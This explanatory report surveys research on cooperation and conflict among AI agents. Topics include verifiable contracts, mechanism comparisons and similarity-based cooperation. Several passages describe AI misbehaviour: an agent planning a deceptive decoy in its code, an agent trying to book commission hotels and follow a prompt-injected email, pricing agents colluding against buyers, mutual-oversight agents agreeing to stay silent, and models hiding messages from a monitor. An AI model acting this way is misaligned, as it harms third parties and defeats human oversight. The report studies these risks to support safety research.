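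OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84.2 per cent when the experimenters removed the comments and replaced the names in the code with meaningless ones. Smaller models often did badly unless they reasoned first. GPT-4o mini, for example, was right 49 per cent of the time when it answered at once and 80 per cent when it reasoned step by step. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

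How accurate a reader has to be depends on the payoffs. Suppose B's program divides the pool only if it judges that A's will, and it judges correctly with probability r. A gets 2r on average if its program divides. If its program attacks, A gets 3 when B is wrong and 1 when B is right, which averages 3 − 2r. Peace is the better choice for A when

2r ≥ 3 − 2r, or r ≥ 3/4.

If attacking a peaceful partner were worth 5 instead of 3, r would have to be at least 5/6, or 83 per cent. The best models in the test were accurate enough in both cases, but only barely in the second. However, the programs in the test came from a public library of strategies and weren't written to mislead. An attacker would look for the code that B is most likely to misjudge, and B's accuracy against that code could be much lower.

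Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then let copies of Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, and rewrote its own. The new programs, which could read each other's current code, then played ten rounds. The experimenters told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to mislead their opponent where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and ten times in a coin-collecting game on a grid.

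The agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. They exploited the cooperative agents to some extent, but those agents defended themselves and still scored reasonably well. The results for a changing population depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable under the replicator dynamics, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the coin game, agents that just maximised their score displaced both other types.

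In one of the coin games, a deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and exploit it, and to hide this behind a decoy function and a comment describing the program as a simple rule. The finished program predicted the opponent's move but contained neither the decoy nor the comment. The language model that judged which programs were deceptive saw each agent's written plan as well as its code, so some of the deception it counted may have appeared only in the plans and never reached the opponent.

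The experiment is also weak evidence for program equilibrium. The programs relied most on reading each other's code in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, and many turned into versions of tit for tat. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated play rather than from reading code.

A smaller test came closer to Tennenholtz's idea. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program that was supposed to cooperate with programs similar to itself. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves, although the copies had not coordinated. But the prompt also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat, so similarity may explain little of the cooperation.

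### A contract enforced call by call

A partner may be able to limit an agent's actions even if it can't predict them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system that checks every action before the agent takes it, without looking inside the agent. In its example, a family's AI agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which may prefer hotels that pay the agency a commission.

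The two sides first sign a contract in a precise formal language. It sets three conditions that must hold at every moment. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate. It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Since a formula cannot define what makes a hotel good, both sides agree beforehand which AI model and prompt will supply the ratings.

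The agency's agent then works inside the Airlock, an isolated environment that also holds the passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros. The agent can affect the outside world only through the tools the contract lists, such as booking a hotel or sending the passport. Each time it uses one, it must supply a proof that the conditions will still hold. A small program checks the proof, and if it is wrong, the tool does nothing and the agent receives an error message.

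Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that tries to cheat:

| What the agent tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, which pays a commission | Refused | The hotel has no rating |
| Have Belvedere rated, then ask again | 5 both times | The first rating stands |
| Have Hotel Aurora rated, then book it for 900 euros | Accepted | It scores 8, and the total is within budget |
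| Send the passport to an address from an email | Refused | The address isn't the consulate's |
| Claim the fee before the visa arrives | Refused | The job isn't finished |
| Claim the fee after the visa arrives | Paid | The bookings and visa are in place |

The email is a prompt injection, a message that an outsider has written to redirect the agent. The Airlock rejects both requests because the agent can't prove that they satisfy the contract. It doesn't have to detect the injection or that the agency wants a commission.

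The Airlock writes the statement the agent has to prove, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. The proof has to cover everything that could be true given what the agent can see, and every result the tool could produce. It must also allow for changes that happen while the agent is working on the proof. After booking Aurora, the agent has 1,100 euros left. If the booking tool could add a fee of up to 5 per cent, the agent could not book rooms priced at 1,060 euros, because the charge might reach 1,113 euros. The Airlock would refuse the booking even if the hotel would have charged no fee.

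This places the difficult work on the agent, since a proof can be hard to find but is easy to check. It also simplifies the contract, because the two sides state only what must remain true, whereas a list of permitted actions requires someone to foresee every situation in which one of those actions could do harm. The agent can divide the budget among the three nights however it likes, provided it can justify each payment.

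The processor pool could use the same method. A contract might require that A never hold more than half the processors, and A would have to prove this for every job it submits. If A cannot bypass the Airlock, s in the attack ledger would fall to zero for any attack that breaks the contract. A would then have no reason to attempt one, however patient it was and whether or not anyone could punish it.

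### What the parties still have to trust

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold from the start of the contract until it ends, even in the middle of an action and even if the agent is malicious. If the agent proves that the job is done, the Airlock can release the fee without asking the family again, so the family can't withhold it. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock ends the contract and returns the money. The family may still not get a trip, because an agent that never finds a proof does no harm but also doesn't book any hotels.

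The guarantees rest on assumptions about everything except the agent:

| What has to be right | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| The proof checker | It accepts a false proof |
| The description of each tool | A hotel charges a fee that the description leaves out |
| The Airlock's records | They show a booking that the hotel has cancelled |
| The agent's isolation | The agent contacts someone through another channel |
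| The host's software | A modified Airlock gives the passport away |
| The wording of the contract | The agent keeps every condition and the trip is still useless |

Attestation deals with part of the fifth row. Before signing, both sides check that the host is running the published version of the Airlock, so anyone can provide the machine. They still have to trust the hardware behind the attestation. Privacy needs separate protection, because an agent whose model runs on another company's servers sends that company whatever it reads.

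The other assumptions require work, but much of it is reusable. For example, many contracts can use the same careful description of a payment service. The parties can also record who is responsible if an assumption proves false. That person may owe compensation, though it can't undo some harms, such as the loss of privacy when a passport is leaked.

Nobody yet knows how well this would work in practice. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their theory by computer and published the code, but they leave open whether agents can find the proofs quickly and cheaply enough. The work of Duclaux and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. AI agents wrote most of their roughly 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics, and the researchers didn't have to trust the agents because the checker verified every step. But the work took about two months, and the family's agent has only 30 days. Proofs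 about budgets should be far easier, though proofs about a busy electricity grid may not be.

The theory also covers only one agent under one contract. For A and B to disarm together, each would want its restrictions to begin only when the other's did. Each contract would have to allow for what the other agent might do in the meantime. Two contracts that are safe separately could conflict, for example if both guaranteed the same spare processors in an emergency.

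### Networks that nobody can read

Program equilibrium assumes that A's source code determines what A does, and that B can understand that code. But a modern AI system's behaviour is determined mostly by a neural network with millions or billions of numerical weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that giving one network another's weights takes too much computation. The weights also have no clear meaning by themselves, since different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, so B could have a perfect copy of A and still not know when A would attack.

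Lin and colleagues suggest that agents write their strategies as ordinary programs, which language models can then read and respond to. No general method can predict exactly what every program will do, but a model's approximate reading may be good enough. The approach worked when they tested it in coordination games and in a task where agents had to gather food together, but those agents had little to gain from misleading each other.

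A readable program also helps only if it controls the agent. If A's network can replace the program an hour later, or attack through a connection the program doesn't use, B can't rely on what it has read. A's owner could leave A's reasoning unrestricted but promise that only the submitted program will have access to the pool. Attestation could then confirm which program is running there.

Proof-Carrying Contracts go further in this direction, since B doesn't need to understand any part of A. But they protect B only where A has to act through the Airlock. They would work well for a processor pool whose operator controls every entrance, but would do little against an agent that can rent machines elsewhere and attack B over the open internet.

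### Rules that miss what matters

A rule that a machine can check may leave out what people care about. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. The agent can satisfy every condition and still book the family a hotel room for the wrong week. Similarly, A might never take more than half the processors but always take them when B needs them most.

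A capable agent makes this worse because it searches for whatever the contract allows and may find gaps that no person would notice. Agreed judges, such as the model that rates the hotels, can cover some requirements that are hard to formalise. But a hotel could write its description to suit that model, and the agent would then have a valid proof that a bad hotel was acceptable.

Ciliberto and colleagues propose using other AI systems to look for such gaps before anyone signs. These systems could show the family a trip that satisfies the draft contract but that nobody could take, and the family could correct the draft. This should catch many mistakes, though nobody has measured how many. The method also depends on the family recognising a bad outcome, which is easier for a holiday than for the joint management of a power grid.

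Some norms may never become checkable in this way. Two systems can verify that neither has exceeded its quota, but it is much harder to verify that neither has been manipulative or unfair. If owners write contracts only about what they can check, agents will have more room to compete in ways the contracts don't cover. Owners would still have to rely on reputation and ordinary courts to deal with much of that conduct.

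### Threats that others can check

An agent that can make a believable promise can also make a believable threat. An Airlock could bind A to attack B unless B accepts 45 of the 100, and could let B verify that A has no way out. A system needs this ability to win the race to commit first. Ciliberto and colleagues recognise the danger and suggest that some contracts should require approval or disclosure. That would help only with hosts that comply, since anyone can run an Airlock.

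Programs that read each other's code can also avoid a fight but still reach an unfair agreement. As Lin and colleagues note, they can support any possible outcome that gives each side at least what it could guarantee for itself. In the processor pool, each side can guarantee itself 1 point. A's program could be written to fight unless B lets A take everything 40 per cent of the time and divides the pool equally otherwise. A would then average 2.4 points and B only 1.2, but B would still do better by accepting than by fighting.

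Safe Pareto improvements partly address the danger of threats. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the idea for people who let representatives, such as AI agents, play a game for them. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if it leaves all of these people at least as well off, however their representatives would have played. They can therefore agree to the change without first agreeing on who would have won.

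In the race to commit first, for example, each system in equilibrium committed half the time to demanding 55 of the 100. A quarter of the time both committed, so they fought and got 40 each on average. If the owners replaced the real fight with a simulated one, the winner would still take the whole prize, but each side would lose 6 instead of 10 by taking part, so each would get 44 on average.

If that is all they change, both do worse. A clash is now less frightening, so each system commits five times out of six. The owners therefore also instruct their systems to choose exactly as they would have if a real fight still awaited them:

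| If both commit | How often both commit | Average for each |
|---|---|---|
| Real fight | 25% | 47.5 |
| Simulated fight, and the systems take account of its lower cost | 69% | 45.8 |
| Simulated fight, and the systems choose as before | 25% | 48.5 |

The systems behave the same way in the last row as in the first, but lose fewer points when they clash. The change can't leave either owner worse off, whatever the systems would have done. With a demand of 59, they clashed 81 per cent of the time, so the same agreement would save each side more than 3 points on average.

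But each owner is tempted to cheat. If B follows the instruction and A secretly commits every time, A's average rises from 48.5 to 49.5 and B's falls to 44.5. B therefore needs to check how A makes its decisions, which is difficult if A is a neural network. The loser of a simulated fight must also hand over the prize. An Airlock could enforce this by holding the prize until the contest is over.

Even when the agreement works, it leaves the threats in place and only makes them less damaging to carry out. A can still get 55 by committing early, and B still has to give way or risk a clash. A spiteful agent would still prefer the real fight because it does more damage.

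## Mechanisms compared in experiments with language models

In theory, repeated dealings, reputation and binding agreements can each make cooperation worthwhile. Experimenters have mostly tested them separately, with different games and models, so the owners of A and B can't tell from the results which one to choose. Tewolde and colleagues designed CoopEval to compare four mechanisms using the same models and games.

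### Six models and four games

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. Every possible combination of models played every game three times, except under reputation, where partners had to vary. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total. The prompts instructed each model to maximise its own points, and gave the actions neutral labels such as "A0" so that the models would reason about the game instead of recalling a famous one.

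One game was the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the processor pool. The other three were:

| Game | Rules | Temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Each of three players keeps one point or pays it into a fund, which grows by half and goes to all three equally | A contributor gets back only half of its own point |
| Traveller's dilemma | Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that many points. If not, both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player that named it and minus 2 for the other | Naming 4 against a 5 earns 6 instead of 5, and undercutting pays at every step down to 2 |
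| Trust | One player may invest and the other may share the proceeds. Each gets 10 if both do so, and 4 if neither does | By keeping the proceeds, the second player gets 20 and leaves the investor with nothing |

Tewolde and colleagues put all the results on one scale, where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates fully.

### Mediators and payment contracts

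Under repetition, the same players stayed together, with a 0.8 chance of another round after each one, and saw the results of the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round. In a simpler version, each player saw its partner's recent encounters, and in a richer one it also saw the recent encounters of that partner's former partners, and so on further back.

Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party whose plan is public. Suppose a mediator divides the processor pool if both A and B delegate to it, and attacks on behalf of whichever system delegates alone. The payoffs become:

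| | B delegates | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A attacks** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too and only 1 by attacking. If B attacks, the mediator attacks for A, which is what A would have done anyway. A therefore never does worse by delegating than by attacking, and it gives up its freedom to attack by choice.

Under contracting, players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. Suppose A and B agree that a system that attacks a peaceful partner must pay it 2 points:

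| | B divides | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A divides** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A attacks** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Dividing is now better for A by one point whatever B does, and any payment above 1 point would also make dividing the better choice. In the attack ledger, the payment corresponds to a penalty F that is certain to follow every attack.

Each model had to design a mediator or a contract. All the models voted on the proposals, then played the game under the winning one. A contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

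### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in any one-off game with an equilibrium that leaves every player worse off than some other combination of actions. Each mechanism can support the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of plans that no player would gain by abandoning at any stage, even after someone has deviated. Repetition and the richer form of reputation can do this only if the continuation probability δ is high enough.

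The proofs all use versions of the grim trigger, with the bad equilibrium as the punishment. With a mediator, the trigger is part of the mediator's plan. With reputation, a player loses its good standing only by defecting against partners who are in good standing themselves.

That last rule, like stern judging, requires the richer record because observers must know the standing of both players. For the simpler record, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats a player would not want to carry out. The same weaker guarantee applies to repetition and to both forms of reputation when players see only the last few rounds, as they did in the experiment.

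Three rounds of punishment are still enough to deter cheating in all four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cheater gains one point and then expects to lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95, over the next three rounds. The trust game has the smallest margin proportionally, since a cheater gains 10 points and expects to lose about 11.7.

### The scores

The table shows the average score in each game, and then the average over all four when every model is equally common and after selection has favoured the models that earn more:

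| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | All four | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, richer record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | not tested |
| Reputation, simpler record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
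| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracting did best on average, mainly because it still worked in the public goods game. In the trust game, repetition did best. The order almost reversed in a stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues ran as a check and left out of the averages. Out of 5 points for full cooperation, players averaged 4.96 with the simpler reputation record, 4.79 with repetition and 4.33 with contracting, compared with 3.67 without any mechanism. Qwen3-30B did no better with contracts than without them, and GPT-4o only slightly better, perhaps because the contracts complicated a game in which cooperation was already worthwhile. The stag hunt results are relevant to A and B because repeated dealings turn their dispute into a stag hunt.

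Owners will probably replace models that earn little with ones that earn more. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran the replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the dynamics removed GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated often. With repetition, mediation or contracting, the dynamics removed the models that used the mechanism badly. The remaining models cooperated almost completely, and the large differences between these three mechanisms disappeared.

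This calculation changed only how common each model was, without any model learning, and it started with several models already willing to cooperate. The result is therefore compatible with Skyrms's finding that selection alone does not move a population out of universal defection. Reputation had no comparable test because the calculation requires each model's earnings against every other model, and under reputation those earnings depend on a series of changing partners.

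### Why equal theory gave unequal results

The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but the players still have to find it, and everyone defecting is also an equilibrium. Contracts make the cooperative equilibrium fairly easy to find. One good proposal is enough if the others vote for it, and in the public goods game 94 per cent of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. After the vote, each model only had to compare a few numbers.

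Mediation requires slightly more reasoning. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator, which lowered the average until selection made those models rare. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one action was best but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

The effects of repetition and reputation depend on what players expect of each other, and one early defection can set off a series of punishments. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, even when they would meet the same partners again.

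Under reputation, the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record, and they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against one that had defected. An agent facing such partners gains little by building a good record. The models mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in their written reasoning for 58 per cent of decisions under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism.

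Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to decide well. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the choice to whether to delegate. With a reputation record, the agent has to interpret a history and predict what follows from it, and extra history may only add clutter. The conjecture fits the scores, but nobody has tested it by presenting the same mechanism in versions that differ in clarity.

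The evidence that a richer record does harm is weak. The two reputation scores differ by 0.094, and their margins of error are 0.097 and 0.138. When Tewolde and colleagues varied δ and the length of the record in the prisoner's dilemma, the richer version did slightly better in two of the five settings. In the 2024 donor game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained more when it saw a longer history. The effect may depend on how developers train a model. *CoopShift* (2026) compares the same models before and after post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. It reports that post-training increases the loss of cooperation from seeing more history.

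Agents might also use reputation better if they agreed on how to judge one another. CoopEval showed agents raw records with no shared norm. In the gossip experiment, where recipients instead described a donor's actions in words, most models cooperated often.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

CoopEval ranks particular implementations of the mechanisms, and Tewolde acknowledges that a different voting procedure or a reputation system with an agreed norm could change the ranking. With three repetitions per combination, a result for any one pair of models could be chance, so most of the evidence is in the averages. The six models are no longer current, and newer ones may find the harder mechanisms easier to understand.

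CoopEval told models to maximise their points, which makes it a test of incentives, since a model that cooperated did so while pursuing its own score. But an owner is more likely to tell an agent to deliver freight on time than to collect points, and the agent then has to work out for itself what it would lose in a conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation goes further, arguing that toy experiments with current models cannot give robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in real settings. This is a good reason to distrust the exact scores, but the finding that six models handled four theoretically sound mechanisms so differently is harder to dismiss, because it arose even in very simple games.

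Contracts can also benefit some agents at the expense of others, so a high average across agents can hide one that regularly signs bad deals. On the scale where 0 is what an agent earns if everyone defects and 1 is what it earns if everyone cooperates, the version of Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracting, while Claude averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude's average was below 0, although its results varied widely. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice".

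The most important limit is that enforcement was free and perfect, because the experimenters' software carried out every mediator's plan and collected every payment. If someone instead had to make A pay, and succeeded with probability d, attacking a peaceful B would earn A 3 − 2d points on average, which is less than 2 only if d is above 1/2. If A paid only 40 per cent of the time, the agreed payment would have to exceed 2.5 points to deter an attack. A mediator that charged each system one point would leave both no better off than if they fought.

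Mediation and contracting had the highest average scores, but mediation needs a mediator that both sides trust, and contracting needs payments that someone can enforce. Systems with no authority above them may have neither, although software such as the Airlock could hold deposits for systems that act through it. Repetition needs only partners that recognise each other, meet again and survive an attack. It came third in a mixed population but reached 0.992 after selection, so systems without a common authority may lose little by relying on it once their owners have stopped using the models that handle it badly.

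### Cooperation between similar agents

Two systems that run the same model may have another reason to cooperate, because each can expect the other to decide as it does. Suppose A and B both plan to attack, and A considers dividing the pool instead. Let b be the chance that B, thinking in the same way, would make the same switch. A then expects 2b from dividing and gets 1 from attacking, so it should divide if b is above 1/2. If both plan to divide, A can expect

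b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

from switching to attack, which is less than 2 if b is above 1/2. On this reasoning, mutual attack is no longer stable, whereas it remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms in CoopEval.

Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound. In evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do. In causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice causes. A's choice doesn't cause B's, and whatever B does, A gets one more point by attacking.

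Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a percentage score for their similarity to their partner in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning that it had no influence over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent and not at all at 100, and GPT-4o chose roughly at random. Cooperation was much harder with more than two players.

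The models mostly said they cooperated to earn the most points for themselves, and seldom out of concern for the total. This self-interested reasoning may become more common, since Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models viewed evidential decision theory more favourably. But written reasoning may not reveal an agent's real motive. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) suggests testing for it by making a copy's reward conflict with the agent's own. An agent that cares about its copies as a group should keep cooperating, but one that cooperates because copies share its goals should stop.

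Explaining in the prompt how the similarity score was calculated made little difference to the models' behaviour. Most gave about as much weight to agreement on coin tosses as to agreement on moral dilemmas. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 generally recognised random results as meaningless, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the random score reached 100. An attacker could exploit this by showing B a fabricated score of 95 per cent, waiting for B to divide the pool and then taking all of it.

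Models that judge their similarity themselves can overestimate it. After reading each other's answers and explanations on a difficult exam, the models judged themselves very similar, although their answers often differed. They then averaged 1.62 points in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 1.02 when the similarity score reflected how often their answers matched. Two honest models may benefit from this mistake, but a model that overestimates its similarity to a rival will trust the rival too much.

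With similarity scores based on moral questions, the models recovered about 73 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. Kundu and colleagues rank this just above mediation, but they compare a result from the prisoner's dilemma with mediation's average over four games. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, mediation scored 0.83 and repetition 0.77, both slightly better than similarity, though the two studies used partly different models.

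### Rival teams

CoopEval's agents played as individuals. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) put agents in teams in some tournaments. They were testing a theory that people cooperate more when repeated dealings are combined with rivalry between groups than under either condition alone. They aimed to study larger populations than earlier work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but each tournament had only six agents, split into two teams of three when teams were used. All six ran the same small open model, and any of them could leave a match early.

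In one version, there were no teams and agents played against everyone. In another, they played only against the rival team, and in a third they had teams but played against everyone. Two models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, cooperated most in the third version, even in the first round with an unknown partner. The third model, Cogito, cooperated more overall, especially when it faced only rivals. Tonini and Galke suspect Cogito understood the game less well.

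Rivalry may not explain the result, because the prompts also changed the agents' goals. Agents had to maximise their own score in the version without teams, the team's score when they played only against rivals, and both in the third version. An agent told to maximise its team's score has a reason to cooperate with a teammate. In the first round, when it doesn't know who its partner is, it may cooperate in case the partner is a teammate.

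### Agents trained as if alone

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues against expecting competition to produce cooperative AI systems without special effort, an expectation that the replicator results might encourage. Its reason is that developers mostly train and test AI systems on data that doesn't respond to what the systems do. Other agents appear in that data only as patterns to predict, and developers assume that the world will look the same once the systems are in use.

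Once an AI system is in use, other agents adapt to it. Trivedi and colleagues imagine three restaurant-booking systems that learn to make false reservations so that their users always get a table. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, even though each system did what its developers had trained it to do. When a system exploits a pattern in old data more aggressively, others have more reason to change their behaviour, and the pattern disappears sooner. Their responses can also push everyone into a worse equilibrium that is hard to leave.

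Trivedi and colleagues question whether a very capable system could predict how others will adapt, because past data contains no example of a world with that system in it and other agents will also respond to its predictions. They accept that selection under competition can favour cooperation, but only if agents meet repeatedly, can identify and punish each other, and have time to adapt before too much damage is done. They point out that Tonini and Galke's tournaments had repeated meetings, identifiable partners and fixed rules from the start. Deployed AI systems often deal with each other anonymously or through intermediaries.

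This is an argument, not an experimental result, and CoopEval supports only part of it. Selection without a mechanism did make the population less cooperative. But under good mechanisms, general-purpose models often cooperated with partners they had never met, so an agent may not need special training if the rules are clear. CoopEval also kept its rules fixed while the models played, so it doesn't test what Trivedi and colleagues fear most, an environment that changes because of the agents' actions.

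Training with other agents may help. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) reports that an agent trained against a fixed partner learns to act independently, but that agents learn to cooperate when they train together. This assumes a fixed team, but A and B have different owners. Training with a varied pool of agents suits their case better. According to VentureBeat, Google researchers found that agents learned to cooperate when they trained this way and had to discover by trial and error how the others behaved.

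### The untested parts of the attack ledger

CoopEval and the similarity experiments cover only part of what A would consider before attacking B:

| Term in the ledger | How the experiments treated it |
|---|---|
| s, chance of success | Every attack on a peaceful partner succeeded |
| G, gain | The payoffs fixed it, though Kundu and colleagues varied them and most models responded as expected |
| C, cost of attacking | Attacks cost nothing to prepare |
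| d, chance of detection | Records were accurate, and contract payments never failed |
| F, penalty | Contracts imposed it automatically |
| L, lost cooperation | Players could lose future points, but never a service they relied on |

The experiments therefore provide little evidence about defence, imperfect detection or dependence on a partner's skills. Anthropic's three coding agents attacked and defended real programs, but Anthropic didn't vary how likely an attack was to succeed or how many resources it took. The costly-sanction experiment varied whether agents could punish, but not whether they could detect cheating.

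*The Subtle Art of Defection* (2026) describes a simulation that comes closer to attack and detection. Its agents share a resource that they can exhaust. Groups of cooperative agents survived all twelve rounds without overusing it, while a single kind of uncooperative behaviour could make a group collapse within one to seven rounds. Language models acting as monitors caught some of these behaviours and largely missed others. The experimenters produced the uncooperative behaviour on purpose, so the simulation measures the damage it does, not whether a self-interested agent would choose it.

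A small change to the prisoner's dilemma would test the effect of defence directly. Suppose an attack on a peaceful partner succeeds with probability s, and earns 3 if it does and 1 if the partner's defences hold. The attack then earns 1 + 2s on average, so a model should prefer to divide the pool, which earns 2, whenever s is below 1/2. Experimenters could lower s step by step and see whether the models stop attacking at that point, much earlier, or not at all.

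## When cooperation among AI systems harms others

CoopEval scored each model on the points it earned, and games of this kind generally count only the players' payoffs. If A and B divide the processor pool, each gets a payoff of 2, even if a hospital then has to wait a week for processor time. Collusion is cooperation among agents at the expense of third parties or against the purpose of the people who deployed them. It rewards the agents as any other cooperation does, so whatever makes cooperation easy can make collusion easy too.

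### A price that suits both sellers

Suppose A and B now set prices for two firms that sell the same part, which costs each firm 10 to make. Every day, 60 buyers will pay up to 16 for one, and another 40 will pay up to 13. Each system can charge 12 or 16. Buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices match. The daily profits, A's first and then B's, are:

| | B charges 16 | B charges 12 |
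|---|---|---|
| **A charges 16** | 180, 180 | 0, 200 |
| **A charges 12** | 200, 0 | 100, 100 |

The two sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating means charging the high price. By charging 16 instead of 12, they together gain 160 a day. The buyers lose 280, because 60 of them pay 4 more and the other 40 stop buying a part that was worth 1 more to them than its price. The buyers lose more than the sellers gain because 40 parts that cost the sellers 10 each, and are worth 13 each to buyers, go unsold.

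With the grim trigger, the high price is stable if δ is at least (200 − 180)/(200 − 100) = 0.2, a lower threshold than the 1/2 needed for peace in the processor pool. If the sellers could choose any price, A could charge slightly less than 16 and take almost the whole 360. But competition would then push profits close to zero, which makes the punishment harsher, and the threshold would be about 1/2. For n sellers it would be 1 − 1/n, or 2/3 for three and 7/8 for eight. Systems that change their prices every hour could easily have a δ above these values.

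Other cooperation mechanisms would also work here. A and B could sign a contract that fines whichever of them offers a discount, or prove to each other that their programs never undercut. The buyers take no part in these agreements.

### Pricing agents that nobody told to collude

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

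Matching prices don't prove collusion, since sellers with equal costs could also end up at the same price by competing hard. The level of the price matters too, and other experiments measure it, though Anthropic's account gives no figures. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two agents based on DeepSeek-R1 control of two competing sellers. When the prompts told both agents to maximise long-run profit, prices settled about 22 per cent above the competitive level, and the agents often explained that they wanted to avoid a price war. When both cared only about immediate profit, prices stayed competitive. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience led to cooperation, but here the cooperation harmed buyers.

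*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which Fish and colleagues found that language models could reach prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to collude. The wording of the prompt affected how far prices rose.

Evidence also comes from a real market, though it concerns simpler software. Many German petrol stations adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins by 28 per cent where two stations competed, and by 9 per cent across all markets with more than one station. In the two-station markets, margins rose only after both stations adopted the software, which suggests that the increase came from how the algorithms responded to each other rather than from one station getting better at setting prices.

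Collusion can occur between parties that don't compete directly. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso on online markets where AI agents shop for people. The platform and its sellers can each learn to exploit the same biases in the shopping agents, without any agreement between them.

### Agents that should check one another

Some methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on the systems not cooperating. In debate, agents challenge each other's claims, and in some forms of oversight one model reviews another's work. Both can fail if the agents take each other's side. This is why Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation as the failure in their work on programs that have partial information about each other.

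Suppose two AI agents, A and B, check each other's work and both have cut corners. With the payoffs used in the experiments, each gets 2 if both stay silent and 0 if both report. If only one reports, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so in a single encounter both report, as their operator wants, which protects people. But if the agents can read each other's code, each can adopt a policy of staying silent only if it can prove that the other will too. Both can then stay silent, and people lose that protection.

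The agents may also be able to communicate without their overseer noticing. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and others in which one model hid a message for another in harmless-looking text while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-4 succeeded 26 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 per cent. Both models are now old, but the success rate rose when the two communicating models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked, as copies of one model often would.

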